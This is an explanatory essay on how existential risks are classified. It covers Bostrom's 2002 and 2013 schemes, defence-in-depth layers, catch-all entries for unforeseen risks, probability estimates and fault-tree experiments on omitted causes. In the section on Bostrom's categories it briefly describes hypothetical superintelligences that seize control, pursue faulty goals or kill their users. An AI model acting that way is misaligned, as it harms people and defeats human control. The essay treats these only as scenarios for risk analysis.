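# Classifying existential risks, and the risks that no list foresees

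## What a classification of risks does, and what it can miss

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Familiar examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Since 2002, philosophers and risk researchers have proposed several classifications, or taxonomies, which divide possible risks into named categories by a stated principle. People use them to decide what to study and where to spend money, and to check whether they have missed anything. The last use is doubtful, because a catastrophe could be one that nobody had in mind when drawing up the categories. It is unclear whether a classification makes such a catastrophe easier or harder to foresee.

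### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The definition of existential risk goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, arranged dangers in a grid of six cells by their scope (personal, local or global) and their intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is irreversibly crippled. A Nazi-style world empire that lasted ten years would be a horror, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

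A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The threshold for serious harm is a matter of convention, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) finds no single crisp definition in the literature. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom judges that it would not be an existential one because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, such a war could kill more than 2 billion people, though modellers disagree about its effects on the climate.

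### Four principles of sorting

The most obvious way to classify risks is by cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh separates exogenous risks, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, from endogenous ones, which humans cause or help along. This division takes judgement. He counts natural pandemics as endogenous because contact between people, and between people and their environment, does much to spread them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, also sort by origin, but they class a naturally occurring pandemic as a natural risk because they look at where the disease starts rather than how it spreads.

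Other classifications group risks by outcome. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three outcomes that could be locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Bostrom's four categories (Bangs, Crunches, Shrieks and Whimpers) are also based mainly on outcomes.

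A classification can also start from the system that fails, such as the food supply, and leave open what breaks it. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) describe each scenario by the critical systems it affects, how the harm spreads around the world, and how prevention and mitigation fail. They hope to find that scenarios with nothing in common at the start converge later, so that a single piece of research or policy can help against several of them.

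The fourth principle is to classify risks by where people could intervene. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a danger has to get past prevention (stopping it from starting), then response (stopping it from growing to a global scale), then resilience (making sure that somebody survives and can rebuild). They therefore give every risk three labels, one for each of these layers of defence.

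Nuclear war shows how much the choice of classification matters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a faulty warning system leads a government to launch its missiles, and smoke from burning cities causes a nuclear winter, a long period of darkness and cold in which crops fail and everyone dies. In the other, a conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear weapons and civilisation collapses. The survivors never rebuild it, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them.

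| Principle | War by false alarm | War by escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Endogenous | Endogenous |
| Outcome | Extinction | Unrecoverable collapse, with extinction later |
| System that fails | Food production | Industry and institutions |
| Point of intervention | Accident, leverage, habitat | Conflict, leverage, capability |

The labels in the bottom row come from *Defence in Depth*. The rest of the table applies the other principles to the same two stories. "Leverage" means the damage multiplies in a few large steps, as when a handful of people can set off a whole arsenal. "Habitat" means the environment can no longer support human life, and "capability" means society has lost an ability it needed to last.

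Someone who sorts this table by cause sees one danger, but someone looking for a place to intervene sees two, and would spend money on better warning systems against the false alarm and on diplomacy against the escalation. Sorting by the system that fails groups both wars with a seemingly unrelated danger, a large asteroid impact, because dust from the impact would also ruin harvests for years. A store of food helps against both the asteroid and the nuclear winter, which someone who had classified one as "natural" and the other as "man-made" could easily overlook.

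### Covering every case

Categories are exhaustive if together they cover every possible case, and exclusive if no case falls into more than one. A scheme can have either property without the other. It leaves out some dangers if its categories are not exhaustive, and counts some twice if they are not exclusive.

A list of named dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics and climate change, is almost never exhaustive. The usual fix is to add a catch-all entry, such as "something unforeseen" or "other", for whatever the named entries leave out. Bostrom includes one in each of his four categories because he thinks it would be foolish to feel confident that people have already imagined every significant risk. A catch-all makes the list formally exhaustive and reminds readers that they may have missed something, but it doesn't help them work out what.

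The alternative is to divide the possibilities by questions that have an answer in every case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come close to this when they sort risks by origin. They first ask whether people caused the danger, and if not, they class it as a natural risk. If people did cause it, they ask whether it took few people or many, whether those people foresaw the harm, and whether they intended it. The answers yield seven classes. Even a danger that nobody has imagined belongs to one of them, because it too must be caused by few people, by many or by none.

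It is harder to make the categories mutually exclusive. The border between "few" and "many" is somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people, by the paper's own rough estimate, and climate change is hard to place between harm that people did not know about and harm that they knew about but failed to stop together. The label "unseen" is also easy to misread. It means that the people creating the risk are largely unaware of the harm they might do, even if outsiders have warned about it for years. Unseen risks overlap with the unforeseen risks that lists miss, but a risk is unforeseen only if nobody has yet identified its source or mechanism.

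A bigger problem with dividing risks by questions is that the resulting classes may be uninformative. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on an online forum, describes a failed attempt to build a complete taxonomy of existential risks. The essayist gave up after about a dozen categories, among them a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce, and extinction by molecules that bind to the machinery of cells and disable it. The categories were broad enough that they could cover many risks, but they gave no information about where a risk would come from or how likely it was. A taxonomy with that much detail would probably have been too large to finish.

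A reader of the essay replied that unknown risks might be few, because the familiar categories are broad enough to include most of what could happen, but conceded that those categories could still contain unknown dangers. The concession matters more than the claim, because a broad enough category can cover any risk. In 1900, the category "technology goes wrong" would have covered nuclear weapons without helping anyone prepare for them.

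### What a probability adds

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Bostrom bases his account of risk on subjective probabilities, and he uses the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known then, there was some probability of disaster.

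The simplest reason to attach numbers to categories of risk is to rank them, but the ranking depends on how the categories are drawn. If engineered pandemics are put at 3 per cent and nuclear war at 2 per cent, pandemics rank first. If pandemics are then split into accidental and deliberate releases at 1.5 per cent each, nuclear war ranks first, even though the risks themselves have not changed. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that choosing those categories takes value judgements that can alter the result.

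Probabilities can also be combined to estimate the overall chance of success. In what Bostrom calls the direct method, an analyst assigns a probability to each way of failing, adds these up and subtracts the sum from one. This works only if the categories are exclusive and exhaustive. A plague released during a nuclear war makes the sum too high if it is counted under both headings. The sum is too low if the listed disasters add up to 10 per cent but an unlisted one would add another 5, making the chance of success 85 per cent rather than 90. Omissions are more worrying than overlaps because checking the list can reveal an overlap but not a missing entry.

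Then there are trade-offs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.02, then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves p, so the sensible question is which of them money can halve most cheaply. For a large asteroid g is close to 1 and hard to move, since the damage is worldwide from the start, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and to keeping people fed afterwards.

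All of this assumes that the event has been described. Estimating g requires knowing how the harm spreads. Nobody knows how "something unforeseen" would spread, so nobody can estimate its g and e or compare what money could do about them. Someone can still give a figure for the catch-all as a whole, but the formula requires a different kind of figure.

A partial solution to this problem is to estimate the total risk from a class without listing its members, which is sometimes possible when the class has a clear principle. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports such an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who reasoned from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the chance of extinction from all exogenous causes together is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century. The bound covers natural dangers that nobody has identified, provided that they were present all along, because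 humanity's ancestors lived through those too. Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites, objects that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not have. Bostrom had earlier warned that survivors will always find a record of survival, however lucky they were. The method also helps little with new technology, which has no comparable record.

### Three kinds of unforeseen risk

"Unforeseen" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

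People may know of a danger without knowing the mechanism by which it could destroy them. From 1945 onwards, people often said that nuclear weapons might end the world, but researchers did not describe nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes Ord, who thinks the early fear was reasonable even though nobody had yet found the mechanism that justified it. A list from the 1950s would have included nuclear weapons, but it could not have given a sound estimate of g or e.

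Alternatively, a danger may be possible today but unnoticed. As far as anyone knows, no such risk has yet threatened extinction, but smaller ones are fairly common. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised that it made people ill. Such harm is easiest to miss when it is slow or indirect.

The remaining kind of risk depends on technology that does not exist yet. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so in 1930 even a careful committee would have left nuclear weapons off a list of the coming century's dangers.

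The forum essay makes a practical distinction between unnoticed dangers that are already possible and those that depend on future technology. The first kind adds to the risk that people face now, and more thought about sources of risk might uncover some of them. It probably would not predict dangers that depend on inventions still to come, so for those the essay tentatively favours making civilisation more robust in general. The distinction is loose, since an accelerator experiment that sets off some unknown physical process could be either kind, depending on whether the necessary machine has been built.

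### Three questions for any classification

A scheme can be good at one of its jobs and poor at another, so it makes sense to judge them separately:

1. Does the classification direct attention well? It should lead people to dangers, or to measures against them, that they would otherwise have neglected, and it should not make them feel finished too early.
2. Does it support estimates? That takes categories specific enough for someone to judge how likely each is, with overlaps small enough for the numbers to add up.
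3. What does it do with the unforeseen? It may leave the unforeseen out, give it a catch-all, or cover it with a class so broad that nobody could act on it. Occasionally it may suggest where to search.

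## Bostrom's Bangs, Crunches, Shrieks and Whimpers

The best-known classification of existential risks comes from the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term. Its four categories, Bangs, Crunches, Shrieks and Whimpers, all fall in the cell of his grid for risks that are both global and terminal.

Bostrom argues that a list is useful because people can't learn to cope with existential disasters by trial and error, the way they did with floods, epidemics and car accidents. Someone has to anticipate new types of threat and pay for precautions before the first disaster strikes, so the list has to cover dangers that have no precedent.

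### The categories and their entries

Three of the four definitions depend on "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives than people have now. The names allude to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

| Category | Outcome | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear holocaust; shutdown of a computer simulation that contains us; badly programmed superintelligence; engineered disease; accidental misuse of nanotechnology; something unforeseen; physics disasters; natural disease; asteroid or comet impact; runaway global warming |
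| Crunches | Human life goes on, but can never develop into posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static order that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable | Takeover by an upload; flawed superintelligence; a repressive global regime; something unforeseen |
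| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value | Erosion of values by evolution; destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation; something unforeseen |

Nanotechnology here means bacteria-sized machines that copy themselves and could eat or poison the biosphere. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human's, and an upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. "Dysgenic" pressures would make humanity more fertile but less intelligent over many generations. Bostrom gives them little weight because IQ scores have been rising and technology advances far faster than humans evolve.

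The last three categories include outcomes that a list of ways to die would leave out, in which people survive but lose almost everything they might have had. The four categories still do not cover every case. Suppose that human fertility declined over several centuries until nobody was left. This extinction would fit none of them, because a Bang has to be fairly sudden, human life continues in a Crunch, and Shrieks and Whimpers require posthumanity. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the hazards he leaves out of the Bangs because they seem too unlikely, but it would not fit the definition of a Bang even if it were likely. Later writers have treated slow catastrophes as a separate subject.

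### One cause under several headings

The categories sort risks by outcome, but most of the entries in them name causes, so the same cause can appear in more than one category.

The fourth Bang is badly programmed superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The second Shriek is flawed superintelligence, in which the machine takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. The programming error could be the same in both cases, but the resulting world would be different.

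A footnote to the paper adds a third possibility, a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom doubts that this could count as a "whimper", because the machine might itself be a form of posthumanity, which would make the outcome a Shriek. He probably meant "crunch", since the footnote belongs to the catch-all entry for Crunches and a Whimper requires posthumanity to have arisen already. The outcome would be a Crunch only if the superintelligence were too limited to qualify as posthuman. The people being held back would be in the same situation under either classification.

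Nuclear war can be a Bang or a Crunch. It ranks second among the Bangs, but Bostrom thinks some people might survive even an all-out war. If their descendants never regained today's technology, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, the result would be a Crunch. A world government can be a Crunch if it stops technological progress, or a Shriek if it allows progress but uses the results for very little of what would be worth doing.

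Bostrom classifies conquest by aliens as a Whimper only because it would be slow. He thinks humanity is very unlikely to meet aliens soon, and if it met them in the distant future, after spreading across many galaxies, they would need a long time to conquer it. He applies the same reasoning to a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. The collapse would be a Bang if a particle accelerator on Earth set it off today, but a Whimper if alien physicists set it off after humanity had spread widely. Neither alien scenario fits the definition of a Whimper well, because the definition describes a civilisation that evolves in a bad direction, not one that falls victim to an attack or an accident.

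These repetitions need not distort an estimate. If each probability covers only the histories that end in a particular way, nuclear war as a Bang and nuclear war as a Crunch are separate possibilities, and an analyst can add their probabilities. But the repetitions make it harder to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, because its rank among the Bangs reflects only part of the danger.

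### "Something unforeseen" in seventh place

Bostrom puts the catch-all entry, "something unforeseen", last among the Crunches, Shrieks and Whimpers, but seventh among the eleven Bangs, ahead of physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and global warming. He ordered the Bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he meant the order only as a basis for discussion. The catch-all probably comes last in the other three lists by custom, and only its place among the Bangs reflects a judgement of likelihood. Bostrom later describes the entries in all four categories as ranked, but taken literally, that would make all unforeseen Whimpers combined less likely than destruction by aliens.

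One part of that judgement, ranking unforeseen risks above asteroids, is easy to defend. Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Extinction would probably take a larger and rarer object. The ranking therefore requires only the belief that unknown dangers are more likely than such an impact to destroy humanity, which is a modest claim given how recently physicists made nuclear weapons possible.

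The entry for unforeseen disasters ranks above physics disasters almost as a matter of logic. Bostrom concedes that the particular physics disasters people have proposed, such as an accelerator creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, seem impossible on current theory. He lists physics disasters mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so there may be more realistic dangers that nobody has found. The physics entry is thus largely a catch-all for one science. Any unforeseen physics disaster also belongs in the general entry, so the general entry must be at least as probable as the unforeseen part of the physics entry. Adding the two probabilities would count that part twice.

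It is much harder to justify ranking unforeseen risks below any other entry. Placing them under the accidental misuse of nanotechnology requires an upper limit on the danger from everything nobody has thought of. A long and thorough search that had stopped turning up new dangers might support such a limit. In 2002 the search had hardly begun, and Bostrom complains that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. The exact rank also depends on how he divided the list. If he had combined deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology into one entry, unforeseen risks would have come sixth.

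Bostrom's list of Bangs is not quite exhaustive, even with its catch-all entry, "something unforeseen". He leaves out supervolcanoes, solar flares, gamma-ray bursts and several other hazards as too unlikely. He notes that they do not belong under the catch-all either, because people have foreseen them, so any hazard he wrongly dismissed has no entry.

Such mistakes can matter more than the small probabilities themselves, as Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later explained, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Let X be a disaster that some analysis finds extremely unlikely. The analysis may be sound or flawed, so the probability of X is

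P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one analysis in a thousand of this kind contains a serious mistake, and when it does, the true chance is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure and nearly all of the total. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the error is. The history of mistakes in science gives at least some evidence of how common errors are, but there is no comparable record for a general entry covering unforeseen risks.

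The catch-all is also easy to lose. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, lists the Bangs in order but merges the seventh and eighth into a single "unforeseen physics disaster". The resulting list looks complete but has no entry for, say, an unforeseen danger from biology. This is only one retelling, but it shows that a reader may not notice when an entry that names no specific risk disappears.

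### Two routes to a probability

The direct method, which adds up the probabilities of named disasters, requires detailed knowledge. An analyst would need to judge, for example, how much harder it is to build a defence against self-copying machines than to build the machines, and whether superintelligence will arrive before them. The method accounts for unforeseen disasters only if the analyst guesses a probability for them. Bostrom therefore adds an indirect method, which starts from general facts about the world and can be used without naming any disaster.

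Astronomers have seen no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If many planets resemble the Earth, then at least one step between such a planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable. Bostrom, following the economist Robin Hanson, calls this step the Great Filter.

Suppose, for illustration, that a region of space contains a billion Earth-like planets and no visible colonisers. Let a be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and b the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise space. With no visible colonisers from a billion planets, a × b is probably not much above one in a billion. If a is itself one in a billion, b could be close to 1 and humanity would have little to fear. If a is one in a thousand, b cannot be much more than one in a million, so something stops almost every civilisation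 at humanity's stage from colonising space. It could be a danger nobody on Earth has imagined, or it could be harmless, if civilisations usually prefer not to colonise.

At present the argument gives little more than hints, because there are plausible reasons for *a* to be tiny. The first self-copying molecules may have been extraordinarily unlikely to arise, and so may complex cells. Bostrom points out that finding independently evolved life on another planet would therefore be bad news, especially if it were multicellular. It would suggest that the early steps are easier than people had hoped, which makes it more likely that the Great Filter lies ahead.

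Another indirect argument comes from observation selection effects, the ways the existence of observers biases what they observe. In the Doomsday argument, a person reasons as if they were a random member of all the humans who will ever live. Suppose you are about the hundred-billionth human, and consider two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Your birth rank has a probability of one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. If you began by thinking the two totals equally likely, you should now favour the smaller by a thousand to one, and expect humanity to end fairly soon. This argument also identifies no cause. Bostrom considers it highly controversial, and thinks it should not be applied to humanity's actual situation because some of the conditions it needs do not hold.

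His own simulation argument has a similar form. Anyone who denies living in a computer simulation must accept that either humanity is almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage, or almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. The first possibility covers every kind of failure before posthumanity, foreseen or not.

Bostrom also suspects that people judge a disaster's plausibility partly by the stories they know, which he calls the good-story bias. Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with nobody left to fight back, because that would be dull to watch. People may therefore underrate dangers that make poor stories, and Bostrom suggests shifting some probability towards these boring possibilities. The same bias might affect which dangers people think of, and so which ones reach a list.

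In principle, the risk from unforeseen dangers could be estimated by subtracting the combined risk of the named dangers from the total risk given by the indirect method. If the total were 30 per cent and the named dangers added up to 20, dangers not on the list would account for the remaining 10. Bostrom does not attempt the subtraction, and both figures are so uncertain that the difference between them would mean very little.

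Bostrom's overall judgement, which he calls his "subjective opinion", is that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. Readers cannot check how he reached this figure, because he gives no probabilities for individual entries and says he lacks the space to explain how the indirect arguments constrain the total. He also sets no time limit, so the figure is not directly comparable with estimates for a single century, such as Ord's. His case for studying the subject does not depend on the figure, because he thinks even a 1 per cent risk would deserve very serious attention.

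By 2013 Bostrom considered estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century fairly typical among people who had examined the question, though he warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. An informal poll of mainly academic experts had given a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. Such totals include unforeseen dangers only to the extent that the people who produced them allowed for any.

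### The 2013 classification

The 2013 paper replaces the four old categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. They depend on the idea of technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so its members need not belong to the human species. The scheme amounts to a short series of questions:

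1. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity? If not, go to question 2. If so, go to question 3.
2. Does it die out before getting there? If so, the outcome is human extinction. If it survives without getting there, the outcome is permanent stagnation.
3. Does it reach maturity in a way that is dismally flawed and impossible to put right? If so, the outcome is flawed realization. If not, go to question 4.
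4. Do later events permanently ruin its good prospects? If so, the outcome is subsequent ruination. If not, there has been no existential catastrophe.

Bangs correspond roughly to human extinction, Crunches to permanent stagnation and Shrieks to flawed realization. Bostrom now divides the old Whimpers between flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He treats a harmful evolutionary competition as flawed realization if it was built into the way humanity reached maturity, so that a good beginning was bound to decay. An alien attack on a civilisation that had started well would be subsequent ruination, however long the attack took.

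The new scheme closes the gap in the old one. A slow decline in fertility that ended the human race before technological maturity would count as human extinction, since speed no longer matters. The scheme also needs no catch-all, because its questions can be answered even for a danger nobody has imagined.

The categories of permanent stagnation and extinction before maturity still overlap. One form of stagnation is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Bostrom says in a note that such a cycle would eventually end in extinction without maturity. The brightening sun may also make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, which would kill any species still unable to leave. Most stagnation would therefore also eventually end in extinction before maturity, and Bostrom does not specify how long humanity must last for a case to count as stagnation.

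Categories this broad give researchers less guidance. Someone could set up a research programme on almost any of the nineteen named entries in the 2002 list, but not on "human extinction" alone. That name may also mislead someone looking there for every way in which all humans could die, because the definition of humanity is broad. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is a future in which unconscious machines have replaced biological intelligence. Even if the machines had killed every human being on the way to technological maturity, the case would still belong under flawed realization, because intelligence from Earth would have survived.

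Bostrom includes subsequent ruination "for completeness" and thinks that people today can do nothing about it except reach maturity in good condition. He still needs it for calculations, because the value of preventing an earlier catastrophe depends on how likely humanity is to prosper afterwards.

Permanent stagnation is a more useful category because it leads researchers to ask what would stop survivors from rebuilding, which a list of hazards might not. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a nuclear war, so anyone who fears a permanent collapse has to identify an obstacle. He suggests that survivors might lack some essential resource, or that their genes might have deteriorated irreversibly. Another possibility is that everyone knows how to make a weapon with which a tiny group can bring down civilisation, and nobody can erase that knowledge. Researchers could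 investigate each of these obstacles without knowing which disaster caused the collapse.

### Whose idea of potential?

Both classifications depend on an ideal of what humanity should become, and many people do not share it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, imagine people living sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definitions, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same broad class as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that comparison wrong. They trace the comparison to a combination of transhumanism (the view that there is value in becoming posthuman), utilitarianism and an overriding concern for the distant future. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, similarly find an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview behind the first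 wave of research on existential risk.

As evidence that the ideal is unusual, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They accept that an unusual view can be correct, but argue that a field concerned with everyone's future should not build its definitions on this ideal, because researchers cannot identify threats to humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. They credit Bostrom with stating his values openly, since readers can then reject them. They think vaguer definitions, such as those based on lost "potential" or "value", are worse in this respect because they hide the same assumptions.

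In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom replies that a civilisation can be technologically mature without using advanced technology, as long as it could develop that technology easily and quickly if it wished. People who had that ability and chose to farm by hand would not be stagnating. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. The criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, so a critic could agree that a future counts as stagnation and still call it good.

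Bostrom's main reply is that people do not yet know what the best future would be. Because they may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, they have reason to keep their options open and to pass on more knowledge, better judgement and greater capabilities to their descendants. A permanent limit on technology would take away choices their descendants might have good reason to want. This argument does not require accepting transhumanism now, and it does not favour rapid progress. He warns that gaining some powers before the wisdom and cooperation to handle them could be fatal.

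The reply explains why permanent stagnation would be a loss, but not why the loss would be comparable to extinction. Bostrom conservatively estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ lives if a billion people at a time lived on it for a billion years. Extinction tomorrow would prevent all of them, while the stagnant society that Cremer and Kemp imagine could contain them. The two losses are similar in size only if the future could otherwise have held vastly more lives, such as the 10⁵² that Bostrom estimates if future minds run on computers throughout the reachable universe. Someone who gives no weight to those possible lives has little reason to put stagnation and extinction in the same class.

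Values are also a source of unforeseen risk. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. People could agree on a wish and get exactly what they asked for, yet still have chosen a dismally flawed future that had only seemed desirable. They would have foreseen the events but not that the events were bad. No search for new hazards would reveal this danger, and the result would count as a success under any classification that took today's values for granted.

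Cremer and Kemp want scientists to study the causes of global catastrophe and human extinction, and would leave the question of which surviving societies would be failures to ethics and public deliberation. This separation seems workable for extinction, since people with very different values want to prevent it and can discuss its probability without first agreeing on an ideal future. It is much less clear how it would work for dystopias, because nobody can estimate the chance of a dystopia without deciding what would count as one.

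An alternative typology has the same problem. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) criticises a later version of Bostrom's grid, published with Ćirković in 2008, whose levels of scope are personal, local, global and transgenerational. The first three levels concern how many people a risk affects at one time, but the fourth also concerns how long the effects last. The grid therefore has no proper place for a survivable genetic mutation that one person passes on to their descendants. Torres also objects that "terminal" includes outcomes people survive. Torres proposes treating extent in space and time as separate dimensions and reserving "terminal" for cases in which the victims die.

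This makes extinction easy to identify, since it is global, permanent and terminal in the ordinary sense. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell, or a lasting decline in human intelligence, would be global and permanent but survivable. Torres counts such outcomes as existential risks only when they are especially bad, and measuring their extent and duration cannot settle how bad that is.

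## The fault-tree experiments: what people overlook when a list looks complete

To use a catch-all entry such as Bostrom's "something unforeseen", a reader has to judge how much danger lies outside the named entries. Psychologists began testing such judgements in the 1970s, first about broken-down cars and later about hospital patients. In these experiments, unlike with existential risks, the experimenter knows what is missing from the list.

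### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system might fail. The failure goes at the top, its possible causes branch out below, and each cause can have further causes beneath it. If any one of several causes is enough, and no two of them happen together, the engineer adds their probabilities. If several independent causes must all occur, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a pump stops only when the mains supply and a backup generator both fail, and each fails independently on one day in a hundred, the pump stops on about one day in ten thousand.

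A cause left off a fault tree adds nothing to the calculated probability of failure, however likely that cause is. This is a serious weakness in a method that engineers apply to reactors and spacecraft. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook on fault trees in 1981. NASA relied on qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger led it to reconsider.

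*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. The full tree for a car that fails to start had seven main branches, each with more specific causes under it: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism or mischief, and "all other problems". Some participants imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Others did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the main branches.

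The pruned tree still covers every case, because "all other problems" now includes the cases from the missing branches. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who see the full tree put 10 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and 40 under the three branches that the pruned tree lacks. People who see the pruned tree should then put 50 cases under "all other problems". If they put only 20 there, they have assigned the other 30 to the remaining branches.

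Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to omissions of this kind. The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail and could have filled the gap from memory, but nothing in the diagram prompted them to.

The same study found that a branch seems more important when it is split into two. Splitting a category of existential risk could therefore change its rank and, if people behave as they did with the cars, also raise the combined estimate for its two parts. Giving the misuse of nanotechnology two entries, as Bostrom did, may make it look more dangerous merely because of the layout.

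### Appendicitis under "none of the above"

Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, of ectopic pregnancy and of "none of the above". The other half were given a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that the figures should add up to 100 per cent.

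| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

(The figures for ectopic pregnancy follow by subtraction.) "Everything else" means the same thing in both columns, so the doctors with the short list should have given it about 69 per cent, as their colleagues did, but they gave it 50. Most of the 19-point difference went to gastroenteritis, which they rated nearly twice as likely as their colleagues did, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

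Appendicitis is among the first diagnoses a doctor would consider for pain in that place, so the doctors must have known of it. They still gave it too little weight when it was part of a catch-all category and not listed by name.

In another experiment, a longer list of diagnoses changed what people wanted to do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache who had long taken steroids for lupus. When the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent of the students wanted the scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain, 32 per cent did. Both versions of the case stated that many diagnoses were possible.

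Changing people's estimates does not always change their decisions, though. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel, breaking a description into its components raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on switching. A doctor can act on a suspicion by ordering one test, while a traveller has to weigh emissions against time and money. Setting budgets for existential risk is probably more like the traveller's decision, since many other considerations compete with the estimates.

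### Support theory

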